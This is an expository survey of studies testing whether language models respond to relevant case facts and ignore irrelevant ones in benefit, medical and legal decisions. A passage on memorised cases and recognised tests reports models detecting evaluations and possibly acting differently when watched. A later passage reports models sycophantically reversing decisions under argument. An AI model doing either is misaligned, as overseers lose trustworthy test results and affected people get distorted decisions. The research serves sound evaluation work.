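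Testers should report R separately for each type of fact, because an average can hide complete failure on an unusual type. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the best model that answered without writing out its reasoning got 75 per cent of the groups of related cases right. But four models of this kind got at most 5 per cent right when the relevant fact was a total price, while StartLux's reasoning version got 57 per cent. An office whose claimants often fall just over an income limit would want to know this.

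Testing how a model handles rare facts also takes more relevant cases than an ordinary sample contains. If five paydays matter in one claim in 200, a random sample of 100 claims will often include none. Testers have to write such cases deliberately, and they need more than ten, because a model with a true error rate of about 26 per cent would still get all ten right one time in 20.

Some facts matter only together, as with ibuprofen and warfarin. A test that adds only one of the drugs to a case will miss the danger. Testers can catch it by writing four versions of the case, with neither drug, each drug alone, and both. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used this kind of design on a war crimes appeal, varying both a relevant factor, the precedent, and an irrelevant one, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. This design shows whether sympathy affects the ruling more under one precedent than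 the other. But each added fact doubles the number of versions, and ten facts give 1,024, so experts have to choose the combinations most likely to matter.

### Measuring flattening

**Flattening** means giving the same or nearly the same answer to cases that call for different ones. In yes-or-no decisions it shows up as a low R, as with model B. When the answer is a score, a prison sentence or a sum of money, testers can also look for flattening without editing any cases, by comparing how much the model's answers vary with how much the experts' answers vary across the same cases.

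Suppose experts would sentence five offenders to 6, 12, 24, 36 and 72 months in prison, and a model gives them 24, 26, 30, 32 and 38. Both lists average 30 months and rank the offenders in the same order. But the standard deviation is 23.4 months for the experts and 4.9 for the model, about a fifth as large. The model gives the least serious offender four times the experts' sentence, and the most serious offender about half.

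Spread alone doesn't show that a model responds to the facts, because a model that picked sentence lengths at random could also vary widely. Testers should also check how much the model's sentence rises when the experts' sentence rises. In this example, the model adds about two months for every ten the experts add. The expert figures should be averages over several experts, because one person's inconsistency would make the expected spread look too large.

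Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found that language models flattened scores in a real task. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock and score the drawing from 0 to 5, where a low score may indicate cognitive impairment. On 597 drawings, GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92 per cent of the time, about as often as the best program trained specially for the task. But it and the other language models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples did not remove the problem. Counting scores within one point as agreement hides errors at the extremes, where they matter most for screening.

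Researchers have also found that models flatten differences between people when they stand in for them in opinion surveys. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 imitate 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore. The model got average opinions moderately right but understated how much opinions vary. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated members of American demographic groups agreed with one another more than real members do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites other work that found models flatten or caricature groups.

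Survey simulations are only indirect evidence about decisions. They typically give the model a short personal profile and ask it to guess an opinion that the profile doesn't determine. The most likely answer for that sort of person is a sensible guess, although a thousand such guesses will be too uniform. A claimant's file contains the facts that should decide her claim, so the model doesn't have to guess them. The survey results are more worrying when a file is missing facts, because the model may fill the gaps with whatever is typical.

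### When experts disagree about relevance

The measures R and I both depend on someone first sorting the details of a case into relevant and irrelevant. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures sensitivity and cannot determine whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Deciding whether a detail is relevant is easy for a benefit limit but hard for remorse.

Comparing models with ordinary people doesn't show whether the models respond correctly to the facts either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models often changed their judgments considerably in cases where people barely changed theirs, for instance when an edit added emotional detail to a life-and-death crisis. The paper treats this as over-reaction by the models, which assumes that people weighed the detail correctly. Posner and Saran found the opposite pattern. GPT-4o ignored sympathy, as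 the law required, while experienced judges did not, and lawyers can disagree about which is better judging.

Testers can have several experts label each edit independently before anyone sees the model's answers, then calculate R and I from the edits on which the experts agree. For the other edits, they can ask each expert to decide both versions of the case and check whether the model's change falls within the experts' range. If judges take between nothing and six months off a sentence for remorse, a model that takes off three months is within the human range, and one that takes off two years is not. Dropping the disputed edits would make the test easier than a judge's real job, since disputed facts are often why a case reaches a judge.

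### Memorised cases and recognised tests

A model's training data may include a published case and its outcome. The model can then give the right answer from memory, which is why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names in their cases. A paired-case test offers some protection, because a model that repeats the remembered outcome will fail on the edited version. But this protection disappears once the pairs are public, since later models may train on both versions.

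It is safer to test models on fresh cases. Zhuang and colleagues wrote programs that generate cases with new names and numbers and calculate the right answers. After their first round of tests, they generated 4,200 more cases and found no clear change in score for 32 of 34 models. This shows that those models' scores did not depend on the particular cases, though the models might score differently on cases of a different design.

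Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three big commercial families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

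It is less clear whether such recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models. These studies did not test benefit decisions. But if a model reads files more carefully in a test, R will be too high and the three rates will not reveal it, a limitation that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

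Testers can make the test harder for the model to recognise by editing real past files, keeping the office's own forms and instructions, and submitting the two versions in separate sessions, since two almost identical claims side by side would be an obvious clue.

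## Experiments on language models making medical decisions

Medical cases suit paired-case tests because doctors can often agree on which details should affect the answer. Irrelevant edits are easier to make than relevant ones, since a program can add typing errors to thousands of messages, but a doctor has to work out how a new symptom should affect each decision. Perhaps for this reason, the biggest tests measure how easily models are distracted, and there is less evidence on how well they respond to relevant facts.

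### How patients write

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether a patient's writing style affects a model's advice. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, a more hesitant or dramatic tone, and a change of gender. Four models, the largest of which was GPT-4, answered the questions.

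The researchers' figures exclude run-to-run noise, so they measure distraction (I − N). On average, the edits changed the advice on whether the patient should manage at home in a further 7 per cent of cases. A dramatic tone changed it in 13 per cent, and even putting the whole message in lower case changed it in 6 per cent. Advice about seeing a clinician or having a test changed less often, in about 3 per cent of cases.

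Many of the changes were towards less care. Switches from seeking care to staying at home rose by about 5 percentage points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in advice to stay at home, but the paper's figure of about 7 counts changes in both directions. The models also treated women worse in some versions of the message. With extra spaces, they made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male ones.

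A small language model wrote the dramatic versions, which were at least 10 per cent longer than the originals, so some of them may have made the illness sound more or less serious. That can't explain the effect of lower case or extra spaces, because a simple program made those changes without altering the words.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (*Sense and Sensitivity*, September 2026) gave ten doctors and five models cases with similar edits to find out whether doctors are distracted in the same way. They made 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, and the doctors judged a sample of them. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers counted the majority view of three doctors on the original case as the right answer.

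Some edits were tiny. One of the dramatic versions only inserted the word "really" into a question from someone whose arms hurt after sneezing. But a dramatic tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model, by 16. In case some edits had changed the medicine as well as the tone, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after. The last column shows the average change in accuracy on those cases, over edits to tone and gender:

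| Decider | Accuracy on all originals | Change after edits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The doctors look steadier here than they are, because the researchers picked cases on which doctors were steady. But that selection doesn't explain why two of the models lost 13 points or more. MedGemma was the steadiest model, but it was wrong on a quarter of the original cases.

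In this study the models tended to recommend too much care, and the edits often made that worse, whereas in the 2025 study the edits led models to recommend too little. The studies used different models and instructions, so a clinic can't assume that an emotional message will push its system in a particular direction. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

### Race, sex and income

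Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

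Some of these changes may be reactions to new wording, as Yang and colleagues' paraphrases showed, but new wording alone would not make the models consistently recommend more scans for richer patients. Some of the other differences may be defensible, since a doctor deciding whether to discharge someone should consider whether he has a home to go to. But neither medical reasoning nor guidelines supported the overall pattern. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, also found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, recommended less pain medication for women.

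Ramaswamy and colleagues got a more encouraging result for ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They collected 960 answers by testing it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that race, gender and barriers to getting care had no significant effect. But the test was more than a thousand times smaller than Omar's, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

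Two other studies from 2026 often come up in discussions of medical bias but don't test decisions about a given patient. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. They told the models that the children differed in only one respect, such as family income. The models named the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions. Poorer children have higher rates of obesity in many places, so this is a reasonable guess from almost no information, but income would be a bad basis for judging a poor child whose diet, weight and family history are in the file.

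The models were less consistent when one child lived in a rural area and the other in a city. Western models tended to name the rural child and Chinese models the urban one. When the researchers gave both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the verdict changed in 52 per cent of these comparisons.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to invent American patients with each of 18 conditions. They collected 36,000 descriptions and compared them with published statistics. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points above the true figure in o3-mini's descriptions and 31 points above it in DeepSeek-R1's. The gap for GPT-4, an older model, had been 15 points. This is a clear case of flattening, since a model may give nearly every patient the same background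 when a disease is more common in that group. The results don't show that the model would misjudge a real patient whose details it had been given, and Docking and colleagues call for research on that.

### A test with both kinds of change

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tested several models with irrelevant facts, and two of them with relevant facts as well. The models were given 352 records of children in an emergency department and had to rate each child's urgency on a five-level scale that American hospitals use to decide who sees a doctor first.

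The researchers added one line of background to each record, such as the family's insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore such details. They had first run every record five times and dropped one model because its answers kept changing. Most of the others repeated their answers exactly. The added lines still changed many ratings. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in the study, changed 53 per cent of its ratings after a line about race or language, and 57 per cent after one about money or living conditions. On a separate set of 245 textbook-style cases, it changed about 27 per cent.

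The two models that also received relevant facts were a small Qwen model and a version of it that the team had trained further on about 117,000 cases, labelled with the urgency that nurses had assigned. This is how often each changed its rating:

| Added line | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Family speaks English | 19% | 6% |
| Family needs an interpreter | 26% | 5% |
| No insurance | 20% | 6% |
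| Homeless or insecure housing | 18% | 4% |
| Child is having a seizure | 86% | 100% |
| New confusion | 78% | 89% |
| Severe pain, cannot be consoled | 64% | 90% |

The extra training made the model both more responsive to relevant facts and less easily distracted, so an office may not have to choose between them. But the relevant facts were as obvious as Meehl's broken leg, and a model that reacts to a seizure could still miss a slightly raised pulse in a child taking an unusual drug.

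The original model changed its answer in 19 per cent of cases when the added line mentioned English, which shows that it reacted to almost any addition. But the content also mattered, as most changes were towards greater urgency when the line mentioned an interpreter and towards less urgency when it mentioned English.

The right response to concerns about a child's safety at home is harder to determine. A line mentioning such concerns led the original model to raise the urgency in 33 per cent of cases, and the trained model in 4 per cent. The models had instructions to disregard these concerns unless they changed the medical urgency, so by the researchers' standard the trained model did better. But the researchers acknowledge that such concerns are sometimes clinically meaningful, and many parents would want a nurse to take them seriously.

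The same goes for money. A lack of insurance shouldn't affect how soon a child sees a doctor, but it should affect the prescription if the family can't afford the usual drug. The doctors Saul Weiner studied often failed to adjust treatment in this way. A model trained to disregard social facts in triage might make the same mistake if a hospital later used it to plan treatment, so the hospital would need to test it again for that purpose.

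### Small changes to familiar questions

Altering exam questions can help check whether a model has understood a case or merely recognised it. In a 2025 study that Gourabathina and colleagues cite, Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". The models' accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that they had partly been matching cases to familiar answers. However, people also find it harder to reject every option than to spot the right one, so a fair test would have doctors answer the altered questions too.

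In a September 2026 study by Purkayastha and colleagues, models had to edit medical cases themselves so that a different answer would become correct. Their exam scores were a poor guide to how well they did this. MedGemma-27B answered 87 per cent of the original questions correctly and found a valid edit for 63 per cent. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 82 per cent correctly but found a valid edit for only 10 per cent. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had to alter the case of a young man with an inflamed bowel so that a different biopsy finding would be right. It changed the man to a woman, which did not justify a different answer, and gave the same answer as before.

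This is limited evidence about how models make decisions. The program picked the first alternative on the list as the new answer, and for some questions there may be no small, realistic change that would make that answer correct. A model that is bad at inventing edits could also still respond well to a new fact that someone else supplies.

ChatGPT Health's main weakness was its response to how serious the symptoms sounded. The odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case played the symptoms down. If 10 per cent of patients would otherwise have received less urgent advice, playing down their symptoms would raise that to about 57 per cent. Some effect is reasonable, because a mild description can be evidence of a mild illness. But UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the service recommended too little urgency in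 52 per cent of true emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

### When the supplied evidence is false

A model that follows whatever is in the file will respond to false facts as well as unusual ones. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (January 2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested this with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each accompanied by the clinical trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. They then tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the resulting 809 questions.

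The models could answer that the effect was uncertain, and they did so more often when they weren't shown the trials. When they were shown the trials, they mostly gave the same answer for bowling balls or mustard gas as for the real treatment. Asking them to be sceptical helped only a little. For every model, the share of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. One model explained away a SIM card as "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material. Inside a small Qwen model, the researchers found that after about six mentions "toaster" was represented much as a real treatment would be.

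These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model falls back on the usual case whatever the file contains. The models had learned from an enormous amount of text in which toasters are not a medical treatment, yet two or three trial reports outweighed it. In a benefits office, a model that followed the file in the same way would help the claimant with five paydays.

It is less clear that the models were wrong, because the questions were about what the studies showed, and the altered studies reported that the toaster worked. Mo and colleagues do not claim to know how a model should respond to every false premise. But a doctor who received such a file would at least ask whether somebody had made a mistake. A good answer would report the result and add that it can't be true.

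Models also seem more likely to accept a false claim when it sounds official. In Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, Omar describes a test in which models accepted about 9 per cent of false medical claims written in casual language, but 46 per cent when the same claims appeared in formal clinical language, such as a discharge note. If models treat true statements the same way, they could give a patient's own account less weight than a clinician's mistaken note about her, though the test did not examine this.

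Warnings have worked better in other tests. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put one invented disease, symptom or test into each of a set of fictional cases, and the chatbots confidently explained it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors sharply. A single made-up term in an otherwise normal case may be easier to doubt than a set of trials that agree with one another.

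### Illnesses that change over time

Patients' circumstances also change during treatment, so doctors have to revise their plans. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) used 7,079 patient records from China and from English-language case reports. The records followed patients from admission to discharge, through an average of about three stages of illness in the Chinese set and five in the English set. At each stage, a model had to request tests, reassess the patient and revise the treatment.

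The models did much worse than people. On the English records, humans averaged 88 per cent across all tasks, compared with 48 per cent for HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, and 47 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The models did especially badly at revising treatment. After the first stage, GPT-5-mini's plans overlapped with the recorded treatment by only 5 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a sensible plan that differs from the one in the record. The study also had no paired cases, so it can't show whether a model missed the change in the patient's condition or noticed it and chose the wrong treatment.

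A model's response to new information can also depend on whether it sees its own earlier answer. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models estimated how likely each of two patients should be to receive a scarce medical resource, then read the same case with one extra sentence about the patients. Models that could see their first answer responded differently to the new sentence than models that started afresh. Hospitals that keep a patient's whole conversation in one session should therefore test their system that way, since separate sessions may give different results.

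### Facts the patient leaves out

Most of these tests gave the model a complete written case. Real patients often don't know which facts matter and may leave some out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study of how much this matters. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

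When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They named a relevant condition less often than the control group did, and chose the right action no more often.

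Information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they used the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their score with the full description, and people often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Seven of those 16 people added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Wording also made a difference. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

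These models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But developers can't safely check this by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients got better results than real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard.

The dispute over ChatGPT Health is partly about the same skill. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in March that Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the service choose from four options and barred it from asking clarifying questions. They tested five other models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and blamed the exam format for the failures. They are right that barring questions hides an ability that patients depend on. However, they did not test ChatGPT Health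 itself, and a model that is allowed to ask questions may still not ask the right ones.

Requesting a medical test is another way of asking for missing information. Hou and colleagues measured how many of the tests in the patient's record each model requested. At admission, GPT-5-mini requested 28 per cent of them and HuatuoGPT-o1 requested 59 per cent. A model can score well on this measure by requesting tests indiscriminately, so the higher figure may not mean better judgment. Researchers could assess judgment more fairly by withholding one decisive fact, such as the price of an inhaler or a parent's need for care at home, and recording whether the model asks about it and then changes its advice.

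## Experiments on language models deciding legal cases

People often disagree about which details should affect a legal decision, so paired-case tests with agreed answers are harder to write in law than in medicine. But real judges have decided invented cases in experiments, and the files are still available, so researchers can give a model exactly the same case and compare the results.

### A war crimes appeal

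In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment based on a real appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

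Spamann and Klöhn varied an earlier appeal decision in the file and the defendant's character. Some participants read a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others read one that did, which supported a reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal in public and showed no remorse. The precedent was relevant to the legal question, but the experimenters regarded the defendant's character as irrelevant.

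Thirty-one American federal judges each decided one version within an hour, and 91 law students later decided the same case. Posner and Saran then gave each of the four versions to GPT-4o 25 times. These are the shares that upheld the conviction, worked out from the comparisons they report:

| Version | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
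| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. If anything, they went against it, since they upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was on his side. Each figure for the judges comes from only about eight people, so some of this may be chance. For GPT-4o and the students, the precedent made a significant difference and the defendant's character did not.

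Posner and Saran are too generous in concluding that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 76 per cent of runs. That share was 22 percentage points lower than under the opposite precedent, compared with a difference of 32 points for the students. The precedent was persuasive and not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it, but a model that usually reaches the same result under opposite precedents isn't following them closely. It resembles model B in the earlier invented example, which rarely reacted to irrelevant details because it rarely reacted to details of any kind.

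Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards upholding the conviction because appeal courts uphold most decisions. If so, the model was doing what many people fear, giving the usual answer whatever the case. A follow-up test also suggests this. They asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote on each version, and it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions and 17 in the fourth. The real judges' rates ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, so the model's predictions flattened the differences between versions.

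GPT-4o's individual decisions were also unstable. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 decisions changed. About 20 would have changed if the model had picked each answer independently at random at the rates in the table, so fixing the settings made the result no more predictable for any one defendant.

### Telling the model to consider sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. The defendant's character still made no significant difference. The model's opinions mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work and dismissed it as no excuse for what he had done during the war. But the instruction did eliminate the effect of the precedent, which was the relevant detail.

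Other instructions did little better. GPT-4o could describe how judges with different legal philosophies would rule on Horvat's appeal when the precedent was against him, but when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Asking it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar made it follow the precedent more closely. It also made the model agree more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of the judges' pattern. An office that wants a model to consider hardship can't assume that an instruction to do so will work, and should run a new paired-case test whenever it changes the instructions.

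Posner and Saran tested six other models, each at two randomness settings, with mixed results. Most followed the precedent, but GPT-4.1 went against it at one setting. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting.

The difference between GPT-4o and some of the newer models probably lies in how they used details about the defendant's character. Posner and Saran suggest instead that GPT-4o missed subtle signs of character because it could not take in the longest documents and worked from summaries that left those signs out. But the signs were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, and its opinions referred to them.

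Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student. This doesn't follow, since students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to a written file and worse at most of a judge's other work. A better argument is that judges sometimes rightly depart from the law to avoid an injustice. But Horvat's case is hard to see that way, because what he did after the war has little to do with whether he aided the crimes. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, a judge could arguably treat his remorse as evidence of his intent at the time, but no judge gave that reason.

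### A car accident and a cap on damages

The second experiment used a much more ordinary dispute, taken from a study of 61 federal judges that Daniel Klerman and Spamann published in 2024. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

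The two friends lived in one of these states and had the accident in the other. Parker sues in Wyoming or South Dakota, depending on where Rodgers has moved since. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for instance by changing their occupations.

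Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the complete file 200 times, 25 times for each of the eight versions. GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct every time, whereas the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The results break down as follows:

| Court and designed answer | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
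| Wyoming rule, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5's perfect score is much better evidence of case responsiveness than the war crimes appeal. To get it, GPT-5 had to change its answer whenever the court or the place of the accident changed, and keep it the same when only the parties' characters changed. It gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version.

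GPT-4.1 gave the designed answer in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case, because it chose the law of the friends' home state regardless of the governing law. The test needed both courts because GPT-4.1 would have had a perfect score on the South Dakota cases alone.

The other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and these two were the newest models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout 50, the same as GPT-4.1. GPT-5 might have learned the answers from the published experiment, but Posner and Saran found that it could not identify where the materials came from.

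### Whether the judges were wrong

The gap between 100 and 52 per cent overstates how much better GPT-5 did than the judges. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, in which the intended answer is open to dispute. Of the 13 who had the Wyoming rule, ten followed it (77 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 50 to 92).

Under the South Dakota standard, judges consider where the injury and the careless driving occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. An official comment says that a shared home state is likely to be the most important connection for damages, so exceptions are possible. One judge chose Kansas law although both friends lived in Nebraska, noting that the car rental, the accident and Parker's treatment all took place in Kansas. Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision is necessarily wrong.

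However, discretion doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Posner and Saran read the opinions of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the designed answer. Fourteen of them had treated the friends as living in different states because Rodgers had moved after the accident. This was a mistake, because the standard depends on where people lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

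The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They gave the designed answer in 23 of 33 cases when it meant full damages, but in only 9 of 28 when it meant the cap. Both of the Wyoming judges who broke the rule to avoid the cap said that public policy allowed an exception. The numbers are too small to be sure, but if this explanation is right, the judges were reacting to the fact that the cap would deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, which the experiment treated as irrelevant. GPT-5 showed no such reluctance. People will disagree about which response is better, and the score can't settle the question because it counts every departure from the designed answer as an error.

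GPT-5's perfect score is also weak evidence of how it handles unusual facts. The place of the accident and the friends' home state were the central facts, and both sides' lawyers argued about them in their written submissions. The claimant with five paydays may have nobody to point out why her pay dates matter. A harder test would bury a decisive fact in the medical records or leave it out of the lawyers' arguments.

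### How far a good advocate can sway a model

Claimants differ in how well they can argue their case, and a model might respond to the quality of the argument more than to the facts. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* with 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose split decisions because neither answer is clearly wrong, so the arguments can make the most difference.

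Four models of varying ability acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Suttle and Lillis then set up 20 judges from models of different sizes, with varying amounts of reasoning. A judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates' sides at random, so two advocates should each win about half their contests against each other if argument quality makes no difference.

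**Persuadability** measures how far the results depart from an even split. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n contests, it is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. If one advocate wins 70 of 100 contests and the other 30, the score is 40/200, or 0.20. Scores range from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when one advocate always wins. To get a judge's overall score, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins for all pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of contests. If a second pair split their 100 contests 55 to 45, the overall score would be (40 + 10)/400, or 0.125.

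Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the better advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 per cent of the time on average. For the pair of advocates that differed most, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. At the upper end of that range, the stronger advocate won about nine times in ten on the same facts.

A score of zero isn't ideal, because a judge who never responds to a good argument isn't considering what the parties say. A low score is also ambiguous. A judge may score low because it has worked out its own view of the case and keeps to it, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and in effect picks at random, which also lets each advocate win about half the time.

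Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to separate these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they let the judge decide on the facts alone and then gave it the case again with an argument only for the side that had lost. A judge with its own view should mostly keep to its decision in both tests. These are the results for three of the judges, with a slightly newer version of Gemini in the two further tests:

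| Judge | Overall persuadability | Changed when the order was reversed | Changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |

Gemini and GPT-5-nano have almost the same persuadability score but judge very differently. Gemini usually kept its decision. GPT-5-nano accepted almost any argument it was given alone, and when it was given both sides, its decision changed with their order about as often as if it had chosen at random. An office that chose the model with the lowest persuadability score would have picked GPT-5-nano, the worst judge of the three.

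Claude models were also more likely to change a decision when the one-sided argument came as a reply to it. With the larger of its two reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55 per cent of cases when the argument came this way, compared with 11 per cent when it received the argument in a fresh session. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. An official might therefore get a model's draft decision reversed by arguing with it in the same conversation, but not by submitting the same objection in a new session.

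It is harder to tell whether the stronger advocates won on substance or on style. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real appeal beat copies of themselves without it in all eight match-ups that Suttle and Lillis tried. This suggests that legal content helped, although the effect was small. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Like the models, both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, which the models consistently did. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to features that lawyers don't value.

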